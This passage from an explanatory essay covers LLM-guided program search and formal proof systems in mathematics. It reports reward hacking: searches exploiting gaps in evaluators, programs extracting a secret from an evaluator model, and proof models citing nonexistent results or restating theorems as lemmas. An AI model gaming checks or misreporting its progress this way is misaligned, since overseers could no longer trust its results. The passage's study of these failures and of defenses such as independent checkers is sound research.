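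FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension. In n dimensions, its size grows roughly like c^n for some unknown c. The greedy program shows that c is at least 2, and earlier work had raised this lower bound to 2.2180. FunSearch evolved priority functions for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. Reading one of these functions, the researchers noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within a group left the whole set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which let FunSearch handle much larger cases and raise the lower bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is about 2.756, so the problem is still far from solved. The researchers recognized the symmetry and generalized it themselves, but they could do so only because FunSearch had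 produced a readable program.

### Why programs favor structured objects

A list of points can describe any set equally well, but short programs can describe only a tiny fraction of sets. There are 2^6,561 sets of points in dimension 8 but fewer than 2^4,001 programs of up to 500 characters, so these programs can produce fewer than one in 2^2,500 of the sets. Searching over short programs therefore assumes that the best sets are among the few with a short description.

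Searching for programs that generate mathematical objects, rather than for the objects themselves, often works because record-breaking objects tend to have symmetries that a short program can describe. The largest symmetric admissible set in the FunSearch work contains 237,984 vectors, but the priority function that produces it is only a few lines long. Changing one condition in a program can also rearrange thousands of points consistently, while changing one entry in a list moves a single point, usually for the worse. Language models are further biased toward regular code because they learned from programs that people wrote.

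Five runs in dimension 12 gave direct evidence of this preference. Before the researchers imposed any symmetry, three of them found a complete admissible set, and all three sets were symmetric, even though fewer than 1 percent of such sets are.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, add that many different programs can generate the same elegant object, while the many mediocre objects where an ordinary search gets stuck may have no simple program. Their example is the search for a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. A short program can generate the best one, the Hoffman–Singleton graph.

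### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) follows the same cycle with stronger models and fewer restrictions on the program. The table adapts the paper's comparison of the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
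| Model samples | millions | thousands |
| Choice of model | small models, with no benefit from larger ones | better models give better results |
| Prompt | earlier programs only | also instructions, background and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The user marks which blocks of code may change. In each cycle, the system draws a parent program from the database, plus several others as inspiration. The prompt includes their code and scores, and may include equations or whole papers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, made most of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. The model usually returns a set of edits rather than a whole new file, and each edit gives a passage to find and its replacement. The software applies these edits to the parent to make the child program. Evaluators can then test the child in stages, from easy cases to hard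 ones, which limits the computing time spent on poor programs.

The database combines islands with an older method, MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by some feature and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. A long program can then stay in the database as the best of the long ones, even if a short program currently scores higher.

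Google DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, but others have built similar systems from the published outline. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems.

Georgiev and colleagues usually ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. In this mode, the evolving program is a search procedure rather than a description of a construction. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and its score is the quality of the construction it ends with. A single call to the model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but the procedure it writes can try millions of candidates with little compute. Procedures that make large random changes tend to score best early in a run, and later ones make fine adjustments. The final construction may come from a series of these programs, each starting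 where the last one stopped.

Search mode suits objects that have no simple description, so it gives up some of the bias toward simplicity. It also makes credit harder to assign, because much of the searching happens in ordinary code that the model wrote but that runs without it.

In generalizer mode, by contrast, the program must solve the problem for any size n, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues hoped that the system would find optimal answers for small n, and that the model would notice a pattern in them and write it as a general rule. They found this harder, but it produced some of their most interesting results, including a construction that inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, a co-author. Neither mode proves that a pattern continues beyond the sizes tested, so a general result still needs a proof.

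### How selection changes the odds

Suppose a record-breaking program differs from the seed by five improvements, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing each one. The chance of getting all five in one attempt is (1/1,000)^5, or 10^-15. If the loop keeps each improvement when it appears, the first takes about 1,000 attempts on average and each later one takes another 1,000, for a total of about 5,000.

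If a search must get d steps right, each with probability p, it needs about 1/p^d attempts when it tries them all at once, but only about d/p when it can confirm each step before trying the next. The earlier example of 20 correct choices, each with probability 0.25, needed about a trillion attempts. If a verifier could confirm each choice as the model made it, about 80 would be enough. AlphaEvolve's improved method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices came from a program that took 15 rounds of edits. If each round had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, getting all 15 right at once would take about 10^45 attempts, while going one round at a time would take about 15,000.

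This works only if every step raises the score. If two of the five improvements help only in combination, the loop has to find both at once, which takes about a million tries. If the score stays flat until all five are in place, the loop cannot select for partial progress and the odds return to 10^-15. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because a check that only shows whether a proof is complete cannot give a higher score to a partial proof.

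A step that lowers the score is also a problem, because a strict loop discards the resulting program. A varied population can keep it for later use. If the database uses this worse program as a parent 1 percent of the time, the next step takes about 100,000 attempts instead of 1,000, which is still ten times faster than waiting for both steps to happen at once.

A search can easily get stuck on packing problems, because moving one shape slightly usually makes it overlap another. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) addresses this by having the model write one function that disturbs an arrangement and another that repairs and improves it. The system compares scores only after the repair, so it doesn't reject a disturbance just because it makes the arrangement worse at first. The resulting program fitted 11 hexagons of side 1 into a larger hexagon of side 3.9245, compared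 with 3.9301 for AlphaEvolve and 3.9434 for the best human packing.

Often a person first has to design a score that rewards partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does well with a smooth score and sometimes struggles without one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

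The arithmetic also assumes that each new step is as likely as the last. Improvements usually get rarer near a record, so 5,000 is optimistic. But the example also assumes that the model's chances don't improve along the way, which may be pessimistic. Once a partial solution is in the prompt, the next step can follow fairly naturally from it, even if the model would almost never have produced that step from the seed program.

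### Where new information enters

If the model's training data doesn't contain the answer, these loops get the missing information from the scores. One can calculate how much information the scores can add.

Suppose a system draws N candidates, no two of which tie in score, and keeps the best. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible outputs that score below a given candidate. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, the density of u is N·u^(N−1), which is never more than N. So selection can make any particular output at most N times as likely as it was in a single draw.

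The standard measure of the total change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of this factor over the candidates that selection keeps:

∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N−1)/N

The formula gives a maximum, because ties can only make the change smaller. Choosing the best of 1,000 shifts the distribution by at most 5.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and choosing the best of a million shifts it by at most 12.8. The gain from a single round of selection therefore grows very slowly with computing power.

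The effect of selection adds up over repeated rounds. Five rounds of choosing the best of 1,000 edits can shift the outcome by up to 29.5 nats from what five randomly kept edits would produce. Choosing the best of the same 5,000 samples in a single round can shift it by at most 7.5 nats. A single round would need about 18 trillion samples to reach 29.5 nats.

In mathematics, the problem's definition already implies the score, but someone still has to compute it, and nobody had done so for these programs. When the task is to make a program run faster, the score is a measurement of a physical machine. The choice of which edits to keep therefore depends on facts that are not in the training data, even if every edit is a routine use of a known procedure. This leaves a gap in Premise 2 of the skeptic's argument when people apply it to the whole system.

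By the same calculation, selection makes an output at most N times as likely, so it can't make up for a model that almost never generates a necessary step.

### Retraining the model during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the model's parameters unchanged, so even after a million samples the model would respond to the seed program as it did at the start. Any progress the search has made is stored in the database.

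*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also used the scores to train the model. At each step, the system draws 32 programs from a database of up to 10,000 and prompts the model for 16 edits of each. It evaluates the 512 new programs, stores them, and trains the model on their scores with GRPO. Because the scores are continuous, GRPO can reinforce even slight improvements. The system also penalizes copies of existing programs. Most changes to a near-record program make it worse, so without the penalty the model could learn to return programs unchanged.

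With an open model of 8 billion parameters, this system packed 26 circles into a square with radii totaling 2.635983, just above the 2.635863 in the original AlphaEvolve paper. This is weak evidence that retraining helps, since runs without it also beat AlphaEvolve's figure. Clearer evidence comes from ProRL-1.5B-v2, the small model that had lost more questions than it gained in Wu and colleagues' comparison. On a slightly more lenient version of the same packing problem, it averaged 2.35 after 200 steps with training and only 2.10 after 600 steps without it, though each average covers just three runs. The trained model also improved programs faster on problems it hadn't trained on, so it had apparently learned something general about editing programs.

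As a control, Wang and colleagues trained the model but always started it from the seed program. It did worse than the ordinary loop did without any training. They explain that the final program is far too unlikely to sample directly, so the model has to reach it through a series of small improvements. The arithmetic is the same as in the five-step example.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning has the wrong goal for this task. It maximizes the average score, whereas a discovery needs only one excellent result. Their method, TTT-Discover, instead maximizes

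log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose that out of 64 attempts, 32 score 0, 31 score 1 and one scores 1.1. Under the average-score goal, the best attempt gets only 1.2 times as much reinforcement as each of the 31 good ones. With β at 20, it gets about 17 times as much. A very large β would make training unstable, so the method adjusts β as it goes.

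The choice of starting program follows the same principle. The system ranks each stored solution s by

Q(s) + c·P(s)·√(1 + T)/(1 + n(s))

Q is the best score, rather than the average, that the search has reached by starting from solution s. P is higher for solutions that score well themselves, n counts how often the system has already built on s or its descendants, and T is the total number of expansions. The constant c sets how much the system explores. A solution that the system hasn't built on for a while gradually rises in the ranking, so the search doesn't keep building on the same one forever.

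The team trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps of 512 attempts each, at about $500 per problem. They compared this with two alternatives that used the same model and the same 25,600 attempts. One made independent attempts, and the other was OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve that doesn't retrain the model. The first three rows of the table are mathematical constants, each with a bound proved by an explicit step function. The last row is the running time of a program for graphics chips.

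| Problem | Best human | AlphaEvolve | Independent attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
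| TriMul program on an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |

Retraining gave the best result on every problem where the team ran all three methods that used the same model. The comparison with OpenEvolve is somewhat unfair, though, because its long prompts filled the model's context window and cut off many answers. The gap was largest on the chip program, where independent attempts fell far short of the best human entry. On the Erdős problem, by contrast, independent attempts alone beat AlphaEvolve. Each attempt on that problem is a program that can run its own optimization for up to ten minutes, so even independent attempts involve a lot of search. TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second inequality, and on another chip-programming task it didn't significantly beat the best human.

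Retraining a large model for each problem takes a lot of compute. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes training only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a larger one writes the full solutions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues formally define a discovery as a score above the best known one, a much weaker standard than their claim that discovery requires ideas beyond all existing human knowledge. Some of their successes seem to meet only the weaker standard. For the first autocorrelation inequality, the model started with standard gradient methods, then moved to linear programming, following a published paper. The key later step was to concentrate on the constraints closest to being violated. The organizers of the chip-programming contest said the winning program used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries but executed it better. In both cases, applying and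 combining known procedures under the guidance of a score led to a result that nobody had reached before.

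## What a program evaluator certifies and how it is fooled

A search loop's scores supply the information that the model lacks, so its results can be no more reliable than its evaluator. A score shows only that a particular object passed a particular test on particular inputs. Sometimes that is enough. When it isn't, an apparent discovery may only reflect a flaw in the test, and would then be no evidence against the skeptic's limit.

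### What a score establishes

An evaluator can prove that FunSearch's set of 512 points is a cap set. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the evaluator can check all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. The check uses only small whole numbers, so rounding cannot affect it, and nobody has to trust the model that wrote the program.

*Evolving Towards Better Codes* (Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues, 2026) used an equally exact test for error-correcting codes. One of its seven record codes turns each 21-bit message into a string of 200 bits, and any two of these strings differ in at least 77 places. For codes of this type, the smallest difference equals the smallest number of 1s in any string other than the all-zero one, so an evaluator can establish it by counting the 1s in all 2,097,151 of those strings. A faster test that searched the strings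 at random could disprove the claim by finding one with fewer than 77 1s, but it could not prove the claim.

When a problem involves real numbers, the evaluator may have to tolerate some rounding error. For packing 26 circles into a square, Wang and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap, while OpenEvolve's tolerates errors of up to 10^-6 and the checker in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), another open system, tolerates up to 10^-7. Shrinking every radius by 10^-6 would remove any error that the loosest checker allows and lower the sum of the radii by 0.000026. That is about a fifth of ThetaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve's original result, so the lead is real. But two systems whose sums differ only in the sixth decimal place cannot be ranked unless they use the same checker.

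An evaluator can test only a few cases of a claim that covers infinitely many. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of an n × n grid. They tested programs only on grids where n is a perfect square. The search found programs that produced optimal tilings for those sizes, but one of these programs performed erratically on other sizes.

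Testing larger cases does not always help. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of N numbers with few distinct sums and products modulo a prime. With N around 30,000, it slightly beat the known construction, which gives about N^(3/2). Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the small size and would become negligible as N grew. The relevant term depends on log log N, which rises only from 2.3 at that size to 5.4 when N is 10^100, so no feasible test could have shown the advantage becoming negligible.

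Measured running times also contain noise. Suppose a search times 1,000 equally fast programs, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent. On average, the lowest reading will be about 3.2 percent below the true running time. A loop that keeps the lowest reading will then report a speedup even though nothing has become faster.

### Why rare successes need strict tests

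Let p be the chance that a proposal is right and f the chance that a wrong proposal passes the test. If every right proposal passes, the share of accepted proposals that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

Suppose f, the fraction of wrong proposals that pass, is one in 10,000. If half of all proposals are right, 99.99 percent of the accepted ones are right. But if only one proposal in a million is right, the figure drops to about 1 percent, because a million proposals contain on average one right answer and about 100 wrong ones that pass. For 99 percent of accepted proposals to be right in that case, f would have to fall to about one in 100 million.

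A second test with the same error rate would achieve this only if the two tests fail independently. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) therefore uses a checker that shares no code with the program that produces the packing. The checker allows no overlap and adds up the radii itself. The evaluator in *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems, similarly recomputes the properties of every candidate from whole-number coordinates. The search can change only four functions, none of them in the evaluator.

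The formula treats f as a constant, but it can rise in a search loop. A wrong program with a high score becomes a parent, just as a correct one would, and its descendants tend to inherit the flaw. Since each FunSearch island builds almost entirely on its best programs, the descendants of one wrong program with a high score could have taken over an island.

Ordinary mistakes are much less dangerous than errors that match a gap in the test. *SpecEvo* (2026) examined rejected packings of 21 circles in a rectangle and found that the overlaps were substantial. They arose when a program enlarged the circles or rescaled the layout without rechecking the distances, so a looser tolerance would have let almost none of these packings through.

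### Loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues call the exploitation of such gaps a "cheating phenomenon". It can happen without any intent to cheat, because the loop keeps whatever scores highest.

In their first experiment, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. Such an estimate can be badly wrong for an irregular function. For example, an estimate based on the function's values at 1,000 evenly spaced points misses any spike between two of them. The search always eventually found a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score. On similar problems, the researchers later allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width, whose integrals reduce to finite sums.

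A subtler gap in an evaluator appeared in an experiment on how few triangles a network can contain for a given density of connections. Each program supplied 100 networks, and each network gave one point on a graph of triangle density against connection density. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area under them. But the true minimum curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two achievable points can pass below the lowest achievable values. The search found points that exploited this and scored better than the proven optimum.

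Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with limits they could prove. Removing connections never adds triangles, and adding connections raises the triangle density at most three times as fast as the connection density. So they drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and the search then converged on the correct curve. The error was easy to spot because mathematicians already knew the answer, but on an open problem the same score could have been mistaken for a record.

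Putting a language model inside the evaluator creates another kind of gap. In a guessing game, programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The best programs evolved questions that sometimes made the model reveal it anyway, for instance in a reply that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x + 6) was periodic. Restricting the replies to "yes" and "no" stopped the leak, but the model still often answered hard questions wrongly. A better model would have cost too much, since testing one program took hundreds of calls.

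A surprising score can also expose a human mistake. On a question about polynomials whose roots sum to zero, AlphaEvolve failed to rule out some cases that the researchers expected it to. They had overlooked a consequence of the zero-sum condition. They conjectured two new inequalities from the results, and another mathematician later proved both.

### Smooth scores

With a yes-or-no score, the loop has no basis for choosing among candidates until one solves the whole problem. Georgiev and colleagues faced this when they asked whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the researchers added up (2 − distance)² over all pairs instead of counting the cylinders that touch. Every small movement toward contact improves this score. Within two hours, the total for seven cylinders fell to about 10^-23,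 while for eight it never got below 0.003. Neither figure is a proof, but mathematicians had already proved that seven is possible.

However, a smooth score also rewards near-solutions, some of which don't lead to a real one. Nearly parallel cylinders can score well because of rounding errors, so the evaluator required all contacts to lie within a cube of side 100. Another experiment looked for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at exactly the same distance. If the score measures how nearly equal the distances are, a polygon with four vertices bunched together scores very well without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by dividing the error by the square of the shortest side, but they never found a polygon that met the condition.

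Penalties for breaking a rule have a similar weakness if they are too small. Suppose the task is to fit two rods of length 1 end to end into the shortest possible tube, and the score to minimize is the tube's length plus c times the overlap. Rods that overlap by x need a tube of length 2 − x, so the score is 2 − (1 − c)x. If c is below 1, putting both rods in the same place gives the best score, while if c is above 1, any overlap makes the score worse. For packing hexagons, Georgiev and colleagues therefore chose a penalty under which no arrangement with an overlap is locally optimal.

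A score can sometimes guide the search without weakening the test. For a problem about sets of whole numbers up to N, the score was the set's size divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The first term is at most 1, and each bad pair subtracts 1, so any set with a positive score is valid.

Seddas and colleagues added a tie-breaker to their evaluator. The minimum distance of a code is a whole number, so many codes tie, and the score then gives the search no direction. Among codes with the same distance, the evaluator prefers the one with the fewest strings at that distance. A code reaches the next distance only when this number is zero, so reducing it is plausibly progress. The evaluator always compares distance first, so the tie-breaker can never make a worse code look like a record. This looks like the best design where it is available, but someone has to know a second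 quantity that tends to improve before the first does.

A search can also exploit loopholes in an evaluator that gives an all-or-nothing score. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a search without a smooth, carefully shaped score tends to stagnate or exploit gaps in the evaluator.

### When a good score does not carry over

A program can earn its score without exploiting a flaw in the evaluator and still do worse than expected on new inputs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ALE-bench, a collection of optimization problems from the programming contest site AtCoder. Four systems searched for programs using public scores, and the researchers then scored those programs on AtCoder's private tests.

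In 9 of 30 cases, the final program beat the starting program on the public score but did worse on the private tests. Six of these losses were below 70 rating points, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. In another 12 cases, the private rating did not change. The table shows the five problems with the largest changes in private rating from the starting program to the final one.

| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
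|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
| ahc024 | 0 | – | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| ahc026 | 0 | 0 | +1,735 | +10 |
| ahc027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

These are too few runs to rank the systems. OpenEvolve has two of the three largest gains and also the largest loss. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest that the problem matters more than the system, and the results on ahc027, where three of the four systems lost points, are consistent with that. But the opposite results on ahc024 show that we can learn little about a single run from a public score.

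The same danger applies to speed. In *EPOCH*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran their system on AlgoTune, a benchmark for fast algorithms, then froze the final programs and reran them on 32 unused inputs per task, with fresh correctness checks and timings. During development, EPOCH had averaged 0.65 on 12 tasks, against 0.53 for the strongest competitor. In the second test, which covered seven tasks, its average lead was only 0.04. The two leads are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of programs. But on a matrix factorization task that had been among its largest gains in development, EPOCH fell 0.27 behind on the new inputs.

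Held-out tests like these are a good defense against both overfitting and lucky timings, but the search can overfit to them too if their results are used to choose between programs. They don't apply to a single construction such as a cap set, which has no further inputs to try.

### What stricter tests cost

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but takes longer. For one problem in Fourier analysis, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounds its numbers with a slower, more reliable one that uses exact fractions. Another option is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit that always contain the true value of each number. Georgiev and colleagues suggest using it to confirm their spherical designs, which are sets of points balanced very evenly over a sphere. They had accepted any set with an error below 10^-8, which does not prove that an exact design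 exists nearby.

A strict test may also give a lower figure. Georgiev and colleagues searched for the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so they wrote their own evaluator, which counts only the small cells that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the movement. It guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below their estimate of 1.84. The loss seems acceptable, since even the guaranteed volume exceeds their estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs.

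Staged evaluation, which AlphaEvolve uses to save computing time, has two risks. A poor early test can discard good programs. If the strict test is run only at the end of the search, the search may use all its computing time on programs that exploit a gap in a faster test. *EvoAlloc* (2026) has an agent decide whether each program gets a partial evaluation, a full one or none. For circle packing, it omits the partial evaluation.

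EPOCH also requires each proposal to include a hypothesis, a predicted effect and a test that could refute the hypothesis. Every check returns "supported", "refuted" or "unresolved", and the system keeps a candidate only if all the applicable checks support it. Guo and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on six tuning tasks. The average score fell from 77 to 36 without the attempts at refutation and to 40 without the admission rules. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because on each task the worst version scores 0 and the best scores 100, however close their results are. They also measure success at tuning rather than the number of false discoveries.

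The rules also limit the scope of each claim, so a result that has passed a finite test supports only a claim about what the test covered.

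## Proof checkers as verifiers

A proof checker can certify a claim about infinitely many cases because it checks an argument, while a program evaluator's results cover only the cases it ran.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and proofs. The theorem below is that if a, b and c are evenly spaced, as in the puzzle about sets of numbers, they stay evenly spaced when we add the same number d to each.

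```lean
theorem shift (a b c : Nat) (h : a + c = 2*b) : ∀ d, (a+d) + (c+d) = 2*(b+d) := by
  intro d
  omega
```

The top line is the statement. It declares a, b and c to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), assumes under the name `h` that b is halfway between a and c, and gives the conclusion, where ∀ d means "for every d". The two lines below it are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that changes the goal, which is what remains to be proved. `intro d` takes an arbitrary d, so the goal becomes the equation for that d. `omega` runs a program for simple arithmetic, which derives the equation from `h` and completes the proof.

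Nobody has to trust the `omega` tactic, because it has to produce a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of that proof. A bug in `omega` could stop it from finding a proof, but a wrong proof should not get past the kernel.

An evaluator could confirm the equation for all numbers up to 1,000 without showing that it holds for 1,001. The proof assumes only `h` about a, b and c, so it covers every case in which `h` is true. Proofs about programs can be just as general. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI model translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed the library's test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

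The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that it exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain data types. The developers fixed the error an hour after someone reported it. Checking proofs with several independent kernels is a good defense, since a false proof has to pass all of them, and a kernel called nanoda did not have this bug. But according to the release notes of Lean (2026), Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

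A search is unlikely to stumble on such a proof, but rewarding every accepted proof does nothing to steer the search away from one. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it outside that environment, and confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement.

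### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, like some earlier systems, combines a language model with a search for proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) outlines the method, which the company published in full in *Nature* in 2025.

AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written, so Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. An inaccurate translation could still be useful for training, because it was usually a statement that could be proved or disproved, and AlphaProof tried to do both.

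To prove a statement, AlphaProof searches a tree. Each position in the tree is a set of open goals, and each move is a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new goals, or an error if the tactic doesn't apply. With ten plausible tactics at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 tactics, so the search has to be very selective. AlphaProof uses the algorithm behind AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. *AlphaProof and the IMO* describes a neural network that predicts how promising a move is and a tree search that uses these predictions to look several moves ahead. Unlike a chess move, a tactic can split a goal into several, all of which need a proof, so a tactic that produces four easy goals and one impossible one doesn't lead to a proof.

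Whenever the search finds a proof, training makes the model more likely to propose steps like those in the proof, which lets the system solve harder problems. AlphaProof trained this way on millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 olympiad.

This kind of training can't learn from a problem so hard that every attempt fails. During the contest, AlphaProof therefore generated variations of each problem, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption, and trained on those until it could solve the original. TTT-Discover also retrains its model during a search, but it uses a continuous score to reward slight progress, whereas AlphaProof used a range of easier problems as intermediate steps.

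Four of the six problems also asked for an answer, such as all functions with some property, which had to be proposed before a proof could begin. According to the *Nature* paper, as quoted by a reader in the thread Wieser (2025) opened, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them every time.

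People translated the contest problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

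General-purpose models have since overtaken AlphaProof. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave such models access to Lean in a simple loop, without tree search or special training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad for about $8 each. GPT-5.5 proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate contest. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's 50 proofs with spending limited to under 30 cents per problem.

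### From a verdict to guidance

The FunSearch paper leaves out theorem proving because a yes-or-no verdict gives no credit for a partial proof. But after every edit, the proof checker Lean also reports where the proof fails, why, and which goals are still open.

Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. A model can write a proof that uses five lemmas (smaller statements on the way to the theorem), put `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, and have Lean confirm that the theorem follows from them. Lean can then check a proof of each lemma separately, so the model can keep each proof it finds, much as FunSearch keeps each improvement, and doesn't have to get all five right at once.

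Moalla and colleagues measured how the way a model gets this feedback affects its results. Their loop lets the model make small edits to a file and returns Lean's response after each one. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, the loop solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems. AxProverBase, a loop that rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, solved 18 with the same model and budget. The comparison overstates the benefit of small edits, since 42 percent of AxProverBase's failed checks came from trying to load a library file that didn't exist, an error that cannot occur in the other loop.

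AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), applies these ideas to research problems. Its input is a Lean file that contains the theorem, `sorry` in place of a proof, and markers around the parts that may change. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file and can send open goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. A disproof shows that the current plan depends on something false.

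One of the problems it solved, number 125 on a public list of Erdős problems, is about two sets. Set A contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and set B contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the whole numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level once N is large.

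Counting doesn't settle the question. A has about N^0.63 members up to N and B has about N^0.5, which gives more than enough pairs to cover every number, but there are gaps in the sums where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3^5 is 243 and 4^4 is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so their sums stop at 206. Every other sum is at least 243, so none of the numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum.

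In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues use as an illustration, the model first split the problem into four goals. AlphaProof proved three, but the fourth contained most of the difficulty. The model then broke that goal into smaller pieces, including a lemma that powers of 3 and 4 come close to each other at suitable scales and another about the gaps there. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest. The full proof works by repeatedly thinning out the set of sums at such scales, which shows that the set's lower density is zero.

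Nexus can also run an evolutionary search over unfinished proofs, which requires a score for each one. A cheaper model compares pairs of these proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rest only on a model's judgment, but they can't cause a false proof to be accepted because the system uses them only to choose where to search next.

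Models that search for proofs with a checker can still waste a lot of effort. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined highly rated failures, they found that the model often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in other words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it left a lemma unproved and described it as a known result, but no such result existed. A proof with four of five goals closed may therefore be no closer to completion than one with none closed.

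The full system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. One had been open for 56 years, and its solution combines the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard tool for problems about divisibility, with sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers. Both are well known, so a procedure-bound model could reach this kind of result. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine. A simpler version of Nexus, without AlphaProof or the evolutionary search, later solved them all, though two of them cost two to five times as much.

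### The Kakeya pipeline

In these cases, people supplied the statement and the system looked for a proof. In one experiment, Google DeepMind's systems also found the object the theorem is about.

The problem uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, where numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then wrap around. A point in d dimensions is a list of d such numbers, so there are p^d points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible.

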